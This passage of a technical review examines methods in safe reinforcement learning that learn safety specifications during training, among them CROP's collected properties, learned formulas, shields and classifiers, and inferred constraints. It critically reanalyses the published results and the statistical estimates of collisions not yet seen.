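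Most of the ten policies must have collided dozens of times, because the average is 84.9 collisions and the reported standard deviation is 28.6. A single bad run would give a much larger standard deviation. If nine of the runs had two collisions each, the tenth would need 831 to bring the average to 84.9, and the standard deviation would be about 262.

The figure also fits poorly with the agent's training. The cost limits of 5 and 12 were averages over at most three penalty-based agents, including the one with the hand-written list. Since costs can't be negative, that agent's average cost in training was at most 36, or at most 15 with fixed obstacles. If the units are the same, its collisions must have more than doubled in the new arena, while those of the other agents fell below the training averages.

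This result is just as hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where the agent with three hand-written properties and a generated one had 30% fewer collisions than the agent with the plain penalty. Even that study's agent with no safety method had only 52.0 collisions. The absolute numbers aren't comparable, because the two studies used different sensors and may have used different test arenas. But these differences don't obviously explain why a hand-written list would go from somewhat better than a plain penalty to 35 times worse.

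One possible explanation is that the agent in the CROP study had no generated property. A hand-written list penalises only behaviour that meets its pre-conditions, whereas a plain penalty applies to every collision. An agent trained with the list could therefore learn to follow its rules without learning to avoid other collisions, and an arena with unfamiliar obstacles would expose this. If so, the generated property accounted for most of the effect in the earlier study, and a hand-written list should never be the only penalty. A problem with this explanation is that the agent should then also have collided often in training.

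The row could also contain a mistake, such as giving totals where the other rows give averages. Its violation value, 79.7, is about as inflated as its cost, so such a mistake would have affected both columns. The number of targets, 8.2, looks normal. Rerunning the ten policies in the same arena would show which explanation is right, but until someone does, the 84.9 is weak evidence either way.

Marzari and colleagues also ran policies trained with CROP and with hand-written properties on a real TurtleBot3 in several difficult situations and published a video. These tests show that the policies work outside the simulator, but the paper gives no collision counts for them.

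### Verification against five hand-written properties

The formal verification after training gives the fairest comparison in the CROP study, because it checks all the policies against the same five hand-written properties. Each value is an average over the ten runs.

| Forbidden action | Moving obstacles: CROP | Moving obstacles: hand-written | Fixed obstacles: CROP | Fixed obstacles: hand-written |
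|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Left | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Forward and right | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Forward and left | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.66 | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.89 |

The plain penalty had totals of 2.17 with moving obstacles and 2.58 with fixed ones, and the constrained method had 2.03 and 2.22. CROP therefore had the lowest total in both arenas. It did worse than the hand-written list in both arenas on the rules against turning right and left, but better on the three rules that involve driving forward.

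It is unclear whether the values are percentages or fractions. They are labelled as percentages in the caption, which would mean that every method chose the forbidden action in less than 1% of each region. If they are fractions, like the violation values in the rest of the literature, the share was as high as 63% for some rules. The methods rank the same either way, but the difference matters greatly for judging whether the robots are safe.

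CROP's result is respectable given that the test favoured the other agent, which had trained on these rules or very similar ones, while CROP had never received them. An agent that learns from its own crashes can evidently learn much of what an expert would have told it.

The evidence that CROP is better than the hand-written list is weaker than the evidence that it is better than the plain penalty. If the five values are treated as independent, the difference between the totals for CROP and the hand-written list gives a t of about 1.4 with moving obstacles and 0.9 with fixed ones, and neither is significant. Of the ten comparisons on single rules, only the one for "forward and right" among moving obstacles is significant at the 5% level. In ten independent comparisons with no real differences, at least one would be significant by chance about 40% of the time. For CROP against the plain penalty,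 t is about 5 in both arenas under the same assumption.

These totals also failed to predict the collisions in the unseen arena, although Marzari and colleagues write that a lower violation value translates into fewer collisions. The agent with the hand-written list had the second-lowest totals and by far the most collisions, while the one with the plain penalty had the highest totals and hardly any collisions. Either the 84.9 is wrong, or a policy can respect the five rules fairly well and still collide constantly in situations they don't cover.

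### Violation values from different lists

Comparing the two agents' violation values is less fair during training than after it, because the CROP agent's value comes from the properties it has collected and the other agent's value comes from the hand-written ones.

A robot can look much safer than another with the same policy if the two are scored on different properties. Suppose both robots drive forward whenever the front reading is at least 0.02. On a hand-written property that covers readings from 0 to 0.05, the violation value is 0.6, because the robot drives forward in three fifths of the interval. On a collected property that covers only readings from 0 to 0.02, the violation value is zero.

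The bias can also go the other way, because merging can add safe states to a collected property, and correct decisions in those states then count as violations. The set of properties changes from one attempt to the next, so even a single agent's values at two points in training are not strictly comparable. The researchers used a fixed set of test properties after training, and using one during training would have solved the problem there too.

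### Sampled states reported as collisions

Marzari and colleagues convert differences in violation value into collisions avoided. They report that CROP's 5.87-point advantage over the plain penalty corresponds to 11,740 fewer collisions, and its 0.09-point advantage over the hand-written list corresponds to 180 fewer.

Dividing 11,740 by 0.0587 gives 200,000, and so does dividing 180 by 0.0009. The two conversions for moving obstacles, from 5.60 and 2.00 points to 11,200 and 4,000 collisions, also imply a total of 200,000. At 10,000 random states per property, the program would draw that many states for 20 properties.

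The 11,740 "collisions" are therefore the network's decisions on randomly drawn inputs. The robot was never in the corresponding states and hit nothing. The actual costs in training were far smaller, as the limits of 5 and 12 suggest. The conversion also uses 200,000 states for every agent, although the number of states depends on how many properties an agent uses, which varied widely.

Marchesini and colleagues make a similar conversion but describe it more accurately. They translate reductions of 2.2 and 4.6 percentage points into 1,320 and 2,760 fewer "unsafe policy decisions", which implies that they sampled 60,000 states. Later in the paper, though, they also write that a lower violation value means fewer collisions.

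### The number of properties

As Marzari and colleagues expected, CROP used many more properties than the hand-written list. The number of CROP properties also grew towards the end of training, while the number in the hand-written list stayed constant. They take this growth as a sign that the agent finds borderline cases that would be hard to capture by hand, and they argue that more properties make the violation value more informative.

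More properties do not necessarily cover more unsafe behaviour. CROP starts with narrow regions, and it can take 160,000 narrow properties to cover the same region as one broad property, as in the count for the robot with five lasers. Ten properties collected from ten crashes into the same wall may overlap almost completely, or may together cover less than one property written by an expert.

A larger number of properties can even be a bad sign. CROP's set contains only properties from crashes in the current attempt, so an agent that crashes in many different ways will use more properties than one that rarely crashes. The growth in the number late in training may well reflect unusual cases, as Marzari and colleagues suggest, but the count alone doesn't distinguish these from ordinary crashes that the program failed to merge.

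Researchers could estimate coverage in a simulator without much difficulty. They could train a separate group of agents, record the state and action before each collision, and calculate, for each list, the share of these pairs that fall under at least one property. They would have to save CROP's properties instead of deleting them after every attempt. Because a list that forbids everything has perfect coverage, they would also have to measure how many safe actions each list forbids by trying some of the forbidden actions in the simulator. None of the published comparisons includes such a test.

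### The 2025 study

*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and colleagues, 2025) is the basis for a section of Marzari's thesis. According to Marzari, the article combines the two earlier lines of work, CROP's collection of properties and the sampling method of Marchesini and colleagues, and adds theory, benchmarks and competing methods.

One addition is a probabilistic guarantee for the sampled violation value. With the formula from the thesis and the 10,000 states per property that CROP uses, the estimate for one property is within

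√(3 · ln(200) / 10,000) ≈ 0.04

of the true value with 99% confidence. The guarantee concerns only the accuracy of the estimate, not how often the robot will collide, and it adds nothing to coverage.

The study also addresses a theoretical weakness of the violation penalty, which breaks the Markov property, the standard assumption in reinforcement learning that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The same action in the same state can receive a large penalty early in training and a small one later, because the penalty depends on the current network. With CROP, it also depends on which crashes have already happened in the attempt. The usual remedy is to add the missing information to the state, so that the penalty again depends only on what the agent observes. Marzari says the study uses a method of this kind.

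The new benchmarks, SafeMuJoCo and SafetyGym, are collections of simulated tasks that many researchers use to test safe reinforcement learning. They matter because the 2023 studies relied almost entirely on arenas the group had built itself. The methods compared now also include RCPO, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight, and the more recent P3O, a version of PPO with a different penalty for exceeding the limit.

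In the abstract, Marzari and colleagues report that methods with a violation penalty encountered fewer unsafe states and performed better than existing methods. Marzari adds that the cost-based competitors still had high costs and violations at the end of training, and that formal verification found the lowest violation values for the new approach. If these results hold up, they strengthen the case for penalising a whole region around a crash, not just the crash.

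Marzari's results would not settle whether collected properties are better than hand-written ones, because none of the competing methods (a plain cost penalty, the Lagrangian method, RCPO and P3O) uses a hand-written list. The CROP study remains the main source on that question, though its figure of 84.9 is unexplained.

No researchers outside this group of authors seem to have repeated any of the three comparisons. The University of Verona's record of the 2025 article by Marzari and colleagues lists one Scopus citation. The two 2023 studies also used the same type of robot and the same simulation software, so an error in that setup could have affected both.

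## Specifications learned in other forms

A box of intervals is easy to sample, but it fits some unsafe regions badly, such as the triangular region of lean angles and tipping speeds in which a robot falls over. Researchers have therefore learned other kinds of safety rules while training agents, including logical formulas, models of the environment, and classifiers that sort actions into safe and unsafe. Some also compared the resulting agent with one that was given the correct constraint from the start. Nobody has reported this comparison for CROP.

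### A formula with missing numbers

The rule "never collide", written □¬COLLIDE, belongs to linear temporal logic, where an event either happens or doesn't. Signal temporal logic extends the idea to measured quantities such as speed. A speed limit for a running robot looks like this:

G(¬(u > 3.21))

Here u is the forward speed and G means "at every step", like the □ in the other notation, so the robot must never run faster than 3.21.

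Such a formula also gives a measure, called robustness, of by how much a run obeys or breaks it. For the speed limit, robustness is the smallest value of 3.21 − u during the run. A run with speeds of 2.9, 3.1 and 3.0 has a robustness of 0.11, and a run that peaks at 3.4 has a robustness of −0.19. A negative value means the robot broke the rule.

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with an expert who knows what kind of rule applies but not the number in it. The expert writes G(¬(u > u_max)), and a program finds u_max as follows:

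1. It starts with ten safe and ten unsafe runs, which the expert has picked from earlier records.
2. It looks for the number that best separates the two groups. The error it minimises is the average of two shares, the safe runs that the formula rejects and the unsafe runs that it accepts. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the error depends on the number and uses the model to decide what to try next.
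3. It trains a policy with the Lagrangian method. Every step that violates the formula costs 1, and the limit on the total cost is zero.
4. It runs the policy 50 times, and the expert labels each run safe or unsafe.
5. It stops if enough of the 50 runs are safe. Otherwise it adds them to the data and returns to step 2.

They tested this on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot drives in circles between two boundaries whose positions it has to learn. In the second, it drives to targets among eight round hazards of known size, but the 16 coordinates of their centres are unknown. In the third, the unknown is the speed limit for a two-dimensional runner called Half Cheetah. The program stopped when 90% of the runs were safe, or 75% in the task with hazards.

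It needed 9, 17 and 6 rounds on average, so an expert would have had to label about 450, 850 and 300 runs. In the experiments, a program assigned the labels instead, using the true formula, so none was wrong. A person watching a robot pass close to an invisible boundary would make mistakes.

| Task | Numbers to learn | Cost without constraint | Cost with learned formula | Cost with true formula | Reward with learned formula | Reward with true formula |
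|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 390.3 | 8.39 | 1.41 | 57.0 | 54.9 |
| Hazards | 16 | 48.8 | 24.3 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 11.5 |
| Speed limit | 1 | 957.6 | 0.62 | 1.67 | 2,115 | 2,676 |

Yifru and Baheri write that their method "closely mirrors" an agent that knows the true constraint. This is fair for the speed limit, but the cost was six times as high as with the true formula in the circle task and five times as high among the hazards. Each figure is an average over only three training runs.

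Errors in the learned coordinates explain at least part of the gap in the task with hazards. The program placed the centre of one hazard about 0.6 from its real position, and the hazard's radius is only 0.4. The learned circle therefore covers about 14% of the real one. The robot can drive through most of the rest without penalty in training, as it could if the property for that hazard were missing.

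The program learned a speed limit of 3.35 instead of the true 3.21, yet the learned formula classified the labelled runs without error. This is possible only if practically no run had a top speed between the two values. A program cannot learn the exact limit from data that has no runs close to it.

An agent that ran at the learned limit would constantly break the true one. The low cost of 0.62 may mean that the agent ran more slowly than it was allowed to, which would fit its lower reward. It may also mean that the researchers counted violations of the learned formula, since that formula set the cost in training. The paper doesn't make clear which.

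The expert still has to supply a lot. In the task with hazards, the formula already contained their number, shape and size. It could not have represented another kind of hazard, such as a moving one, however many runs the expert labelled. An earlier method needed less help with the form of the rule. *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2023) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate the formulas, but demonstrated this only in grid worlds.

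### An automaton learned from training runs

A shield computed from a model can block an action several moves before a crash. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues build the model during training. The model is a finite automaton, a limited number of states connected by arrows. Each arrow stands for an action by the agent together with the environment's response.

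The program first arranges all training runs in a tree, in which every history of actions and responses has its own state. It then merges states that seem to behave alike. Suppose a robot on a grid moves right and then up in one run, and up and then right in another. Both histories lead to the same cell, but the tree has a separate state for each. If the same further moves had the same results after both histories, the program merges the two states. When the robot later hits a wall by moving up after the first history, the shield also blocks that move after the second, even though the robot has never tried it there.

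The program computes a shield from the merged automaton, much as in the drone example. The agent continues training with this shield, and the program regularly rebuilds the automaton and the shield from the growing set of runs.

Early in training, the usual algorithm for learning automata merges far too many states, because it treats any two as the same until it finds a difference. The shield then blocks harmless moves, and the agent cannot explore. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if the data contain a long enough sequence of moves that had the same results from both. They also treat every untried action as safe. As a result, the agent usually has to experience a new kind of accident once before the shield can prevent it, as with CROP.

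The experiments compared the new shield with training without a shield and with safe padding, an older method that also learns a model but doesn't merge states. They covered seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each. The new shield led to the fewest attempts with unwanted events on every task. In a car-racing game, the number fell by about 77% from 180. In a small grid with a second robot that moves at random, it fell by only 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, while safe padding increased it to 7,322.

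Fewer accidents in training did not always produce a safer agent. In the same grid, the finished policy was safe in 73% of test attempts, compared with 80% without a shield, and its average reward was 0.07 instead of 0.37. The researchers suspect that the shield had also prevented some useful exploration. In a taxi game, however, the shield raised the share of safe attempts from 57% to 100%. Computing the shield also made training longer, from three minutes to about 76 in the grid, and by at most two and a half hours in any task.

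"Black-box" in the title means that nobody has to describe how the environment works. But someone still has to define the unwanted events and divide continuous observations or camera images into a limited number of categories for the automaton. For the racing game, someone who understood the game also had to supply an early warning sign. The shield was meant to prevent spins, in which the car leaves the road and keeps rotating. Its rule was that the car must not stay off the road for several steps in a row, because this often leads to a spin. A program that looks only at the last step before a spin would probably have missed this sign.

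The method also assumes that the same action and the same visible response always have the same result. Waga and colleagues removed other randomness from their tasks to make this true. They did not compare the learned shield with one computed from a correct model, so their results don't show how much safety the learning process loses.

### Learned probabilities compared with the true ones

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues made that comparison in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their program receives a list of safe states and a graph showing which states can follow each action, so it only has to estimate the probability of each transition.

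It counts transitions during training and turns the counts into probability ranges. For example, the data may show that an action leads to an accident with a probability between 10% and 30%. If the limit is 20%, a pessimistic shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The standard version is pessimistic and allows an action if its estimated risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

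A pessimistic shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from one the agent has rarely tried. It would block both, so the agent could never collect the data needed to show that a rarely tried action is safe. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield whenever it explores at random, which it does in 5% of its moves. This leaves about five moves unprotected in an attempt of 100 steps.

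The experiments used five small simulated environments with between 202 and 2,000 states, and repeated each training run 100 times. In most environments, the learned shield allowed about as many violations as an "oracle" shield that had the true probabilities. This is the best evidence so far that a specification learned in training can match the correct one. However, the agent had to learn only the probabilities, whereas in a real building full of people the graph would also be unknown.

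With the standard settings, the finished policies were unsafe in between 0% and 8.3% of attempts. The highest rate was in a task where an aircraft has to avoid another whose altitude changes at random. Updating the shield more often made this worse, with 12.9% of attempts unsafe when it was updated every 250 attempts and 7.0% when it was updated every 2,000.

Brorholt and colleagues attribute the weak result in the aircraft task to the agent finding a mediocre route early and visiting it often. The program therefore has narrow ranges for that route's risks and wide ranges for those of other routes, which makes the others look worse even if one of them is safer. The shield then keeps the agent on the familiar route. In another environment, where the agent flies near a gravity well, frequent updates led to no accidents, but the agent earned a negative reward.

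The designers' choice of look-ahead mattered even more in an environment with two roads, each 100 steps long. One road is safe, and the other earns more but is risky. With a look-ahead of up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of attempts were unsafe, while with 100 steps none were. A person had fixed this setting in advance, so the program could not learn it from its own data.

### A classifier without readable rules

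*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents ADVICE, a method that learns to separate safe from unsafe state-action pairs without explicit rules or a model of the environment.

The agent first trains for 1,000 attempts without protection. The program labels a pair unsafe if it led directly to a collision, and safe if it came first in an attempt or led directly to the goal. It discards the pairs in between because their contribution to the outcome is unclear. A neural network then learns to convert each pair into a short list of numbers, so that pairs with the same label are close together and far from those with the other label.

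After that, the program checks every action before the agent carries it out. It finds the five recorded pairs nearest to the new pair and allows the action if at least four of them are safe. If not, it tries a range of other actions and picks the passing one with the highest expected reward. If no action passes, the agent carries out its original choice.

The required number of safe neighbours can vary between three and five. It is supposed to rise when the agent has been crashing more than usual and fall when it has been crashing less. To decide this, the program compares the share of crashes in the last three attempts, μ₃, with the share in the last 25, μ₂₅. According to the paper, the requirement falls when

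μ₃ < μ₂₅ − √(μ₂₅ · (1 − μ₂₅))

The right side is positive only if μ₂₅ is more than one half, and μ₃ can't be negative. The shield therefore never loosens for an agent that crashes in fewer than half of its attempts, but a single crash after 24 safe attempts is enough to tighten it. If the program works as printed, nearly all of its changes to the shield will tighten it.

The experiments used five tasks from a standard collection, in which a robot with laser sensors drives around obstacles. The main comparison covers four of them, and in three of these the obstacles change position with every attempt. Bethell and colleagues trained each agent five times and report about 50% fewer violations with ADVICE than with existing methods. Their main graphs omit the first 1,000 attempts, which include the collisions from which ADVICE learned. Bethell and colleagues also report that ADVICE still ended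 up with fewer violations than the Lagrangian method, which applied its constraint from the first attempt. In the fifth task, the robot receives a penalty for each step it spends inside a hazard, and ADVICE had the lowest average penalty.

One of the methods compared with ADVICE resembles a list of small collected properties. It stores every fatal state-action pair and blocks any action within a distance of 0.1 of a stored pair. It had clearly more violations than ADVICE. When obstacles move between attempts, the agent rarely meets nearly the same situation twice, so a narrow region around an old crash seldom applies. CROP addresses the same problem by merging properties, but nobody has compared it with ADVICE.

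An ADVICE classifier trained in an arena with randomly placed obstacles also reduced violations by more than half over 1,000 attempts in an arena with a fixed arrangement. Another agent can therefore reuse what ADVICE learns, whereas CROP deletes its properties after every attempt.

The agents with ADVICE earned less reward because they made longer detours. With twice as much time per attempt, they earned almost as much as the others. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), which deals with shields learned from an agent's disasters, warns that errors in a shield can also block safe actions, including the best one.

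Bethell and colleagues emphasise that ADVICE needs no prior knowledge or cost signal, but it does need an environment that ends the attempt after a collision and marks it as a failure, which provides much the same information as a cost signal. The study includes no agent with a correct shield, so it shows that ADVICE beats several other learning methods but not how far it is from the best possible result.

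### Constraints inferred from safe behaviour

Learning formulas, automata and classifiers requires examples of failure. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) infers constraints from safe behaviour instead. For example, if people who want to reach a known goal keep avoiding the shortest route, something on that route is probably off limits.

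The method assumes that demonstrators prefer routes with a high reward but don't always choose the best one. The probability of a permitted route τ under a set of constraints C is

p(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the reward for route τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all permitted routes. Forbidden routes have zero probability. Each new constraint removes routes from Z, which makes the remaining ones more probable.

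Suppose there are three routes with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and ten people all take the second. Without constraints, each person has a 24% chance of taking that route, and the chance that all ten do is less than one in a million. If a place on the first route is forbidden, the chance that all ten take the second rises to 4.4%. The algorithm starts with an empty set of constraints, adds the one that makes the demonstrations most probable, here the one on the first route, and then looks for the next.

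In the example, the algorithm would next forbid the third route too, which raises the probability to 100%. But that route may be safe and only too long for anyone to bother with, so the algorithm needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a setting that weighs the higher probability against the number of constraints, and someone has to choose its value.

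Learned constraints can also miss a hazard on a route with a very low reward. Few people would have taken that route anyway, so the hazard hardly affects Z, and the demonstrations would look almost the same without it. An agent with a different goal might later find the route attractive, and the learned constraints would not cover the hazard.

Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking round an obstacle. The algorithm adds constraints one at a time, which is practical only if there aren't too many candidates. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapts the idea to larger environments by replacing the list of constraints with a neural network. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the network's output can be read as the probability that a run is permitted. Training alternates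 between searching for the best policy that the current network permits and adjusting the network to make the demonstrations more probable. It stops when the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

The expert provides the demonstrations and the reward function, and both have to be right. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. People may avoid a corridor because it is dangerous or because it is noisy. If the reward function doesn't penalize noise, the algorithm will conclude that the corridor is forbidden. Most methods handle this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known and choosing the smallest set of constraints that fits the demonstrations.

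Newer work uses other kinds of evidence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) derives the constraint from preferences. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents SafeQIL, which judges how safe a state is by estimating how likely it is to appear in the demonstrations, without reconstructing the constraints. SafeQIL is also meant to help the agent act safely in states that no demonstrator visited, where a pure imitator has nothing to copy.

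### Readability, data, harm and guarantees

| Form | Readability | Data | Harm during collection | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with learned numbers | Good | About 300 to 850 labelled runs in the experiments | Unsafe runs for the labels, and violations in training | None |
| Learned automaton | Good only if it is small | All training runs, sorted into categories | Usually one accident of each new kind, often more | Safe in the limit if the agent tries every permitted action |
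| Learned probabilities | As good as the graph supplied | Transition counts | Accidents before the estimates are good, and in random moves | Possible, but needs a lot of data |
| Classifier | Poor | 500 to 1,000 attempts | All collisions in those attempts | An error bound that depends on unknown noise |
| Constraints from demonstrations | Good for a list, poor for a network | Safe demonstrations and a known reward | None for the demonstrations | None that the constraints are the true ones |

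The learned specifications came closest to the true ones when the expert had left the least to learn. A single missing speed limit made no measurable difference to the cost, but with 16 missing coordinates the agent still had half the cost of an unconstrained agent. The shield with learned probabilities did about as well as the oracle, but its designers had supplied the whole graph. Similarly, CROP's intervals suit a wheeled robot whose designer already knows that a short laser reading means danger. Changing the form of the specification changes where the expert has to supply this kind of knowledge, but doesn't remove the need for it.

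A readable specification is easier to correct when it is wrong. An engineer who compares the learned speed limit with the robot's manual can see that 3.35 is too high and change it. A misplaced hazard is also easy to find on a map. If ADVICE blocks a harmless action, the engineer can look up the five neighbours that led to the decision, but has no number to correct and would usually have to collect more examples and retrain the network. A formula is easier to repair because it can express only the kinds of danger its author thought of, which also makes it more limited.

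The amount of harm depends on how soon a method begins to work. According to Bethell and colleagues, ADVICE begins to protect effectively after 500 to 1,000 attempts, while the earlier method in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), which learns a probabilistic model, takes about 10,000. On a real robot, even 500 attempts without protection would be too many if each collision caused damage. Learning from demonstrations avoids this early harm if someone can already do the task safely. But the agent still has to practise after the constraints are inferred, and any danger missing from the demonstrations can harm it then. Researchers are still working on this problem, as the title of *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) shows.

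Guarantees are expensive because they require the agent to visit every relevant situation many times. One of the estimators that Brorholt and colleagues tested gives ranges that contain all the true probabilities at once with a chosen level of confidence. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. To know one probability to within a margin η, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong, it is enough to observe the action

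n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2η²)

times. If there are 1,000 uncertain transitions and the total chance of an error is to stay below 10%, δ has to be 0.0001 for each. With a margin of five percentage points, this makes about 2,000 observations for every combination of state and action. In the experiments, this estimator sometimes failed to become precise enough. The standard version uses a different estimator, which learns faster but gives no such guarantee.

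ADVICE also has a theoretical upper bound on the chance of a wrong classification, exp(−γ²/2σ²), where γ is the distance that training puts between safe and unsafe pairs and σ² is the variance of the noise in their positions. The bound assumes the noise is normally distributed. Nobody knows σ for a kind of obstacle the robot has never encountered, which is when an engineer would most want a guarantee.

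The strongest guarantees come from methods in which experts define the structure of the shield and the program learns only what is missing. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed a programming language in which an expert writes a shield with unknown parameters and specifies how to infer them while the agent is running. A theorem prover then helps prove that the whole system is safe with a stated probability. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns transition probabilities as ranges, and reports that with too few samples the ranges are so wide that the program can't construct any shield with the required level of safety.

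## What observed failures say about failures not yet seen

A program that learns safety rules from failures needs at least one failure of each kind. At the end of training, an engineer wants to use the record of failures to estimate how much could still go wrong in other ways. Two statistical rules give a partial answer, one for a robot that has crashed and one for a robot that hasn't, but both rely on conditions that do not hold during training.

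### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a robot has had 200 collisions, and an engineer has sorted them into 40 kinds, such as clipping a door frame or reversing into a table. Twelve of these kinds have occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next collision will be of a new kind is

kinds seen exactly once / collisions = 12 / 200 = 6%

We can see why by treating one of the 200 collisions, picked at random, as the latest. It would have been a new kind only if no other collision was of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 200.

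*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the method to software testing and reports that Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a related idea from biology, where Fisher, Corbet and Williams used counts of rarely caught animals to learn about species that nobody had caught.

The estimate is rough for small samples. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of observations. For 200 collisions, this guarantees only that the typical error is below about seven percentage points, a limit larger than the estimate. For 10,000 collisions, the limit is one point.

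The 6% is a share of collisions, not of runs. To get the chance that the next run ends in a new kind of collision, the engineer divides by the number of runs instead of the number of collisions, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) does in a more general setting. If the 200 collisions happened in 10,000 runs, with at most one per run, the chance is 12 (6% of 200) in 10,000. The robot would then need about 830 more runs, on average, to have a new kind of collision.

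If the program had made one property for each of the 40 kinds, and each property covered its kind completely, the list would cover about 94% of the same robot's future collisions. This figure gives more weight to common accidents, whereas coverage counts every unsafe state-action pair once. The remaining 6% of collisions could be of one kind or hundreds. They could also be much worse than those on record, because the estimate doesn't account for severity.

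### What counts as a kind

The estimate depends on how finely the engineer sorts the collisions. It makes sense to count two collisions as the same kind if a property made from one would cover the other. CROP starts with a narrow interval for each of its robot's 23 inputs, so few collisions would match. If 190 of the 200 were unique, the estimate would be 95%, and the list would be very unlikely to cover the next collision. Merging properties lowers the estimate, but it can also make them forbid safe actions.

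*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that have occurred too rarely in deployment for developers to rely on the system in them. This is useful for collected properties because a single crash yields only a small region around one state.

Collisions that happen together also distort the estimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a hypothetical program in which four pieces of code have run exactly once after 99 tests, so the estimate is 4%. The 100th test enters a rarely used part of the program and runs about a thousand new pieces. The estimate jumps to 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one piece that has run exactly once, which gives 3 in 100. On real programs, this version's median error was one fifth as large as the original estimate's.

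CROP's robot keeps driving after a crash, so one bad attempt can produce several related collisions. An engineer should therefore count attempts that contain a unique collision, not the collisions themselves.

### The rule of three

If the robot has never crashed, no kind of collision has occurred exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. That is too optimistic, especially after only a few runs. The rule of three instead gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the chance of failure per run, with 95% confidence, after n independent runs without a failure.

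The derivation takes one line. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true risk is 3/n, the chance of a clean record over n trials is about 5%, and it is lower if the risk is higher. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The last column of the table assumes that each run takes one minute and that a single robot runs day and night.

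| Risk to rule out, per run | Runs without failure, 95% confidence | Runs without failure, 99% confidence | Time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 5.7 years |

A robot whose risk is exactly one in a million would probably not pass the last test, because it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in three million runs. To have a good chance of passing, a robot must be much safer than the test requires. One with a risk of one in ten million would pass about three times out of four. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the engineer would need 4.7 million runs instead of three million to show the same limit.

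Medical researchers have used the rule since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. They also apply it to subgroups of patients, which would be useful in robot tests too. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 runs without a collision, but a person is in the room for only 60 of them. The limit on the collision rate is 0.1% for all runs and 5% for runs with a person present.

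*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm in a trial before accepting a result of zero harms. Similarly, a robot whose bumper doesn't register light contact can record no collisions while brushing against people every day.

Böhme gets more information from runs without failures by sorting them by what the program did. He then uses the Good-Turing estimate for the chance that the next run does something new. A first failure would be something new, so the chance of one can't be higher than that. If exactly one behaviour has occurred only once in 10,000 safe runs, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3 in 10,000, but the Good-Turing figure is only a best guess. The method also requires someone to choose sensible categories of behaviour.

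### Why training breaks these rules

Both rules assume that the runs are independent and come from the same policy in the same environment. Even ten thousand runs in one arena contain little information about another. During training, the policy also changes after every update.

A robot that always hits the first wall never reaches the corridor behind it. Once it learns to avoid the wall, it encounters doors and people in the corridor, and nearly all its next collisions will be of new kinds. A Good-Turing estimate based on the earlier collisions would not predict this.

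Unknown kinds of collision can make up a larger share of the total even if the robot goes nowhere new. Suppose the robot has 200 collisions per 1,000 runs, 188 of known kinds and 12 of unknown kinds. Suppose also that training with a list of collected properties prevents 90% of the collisions of known kinds and none of the others. The total falls to about 31, but the share of unknown kinds rises from 6% to 39%. The growing number of properties late in CROP's training would fit this pattern, though it has other possible explanations.

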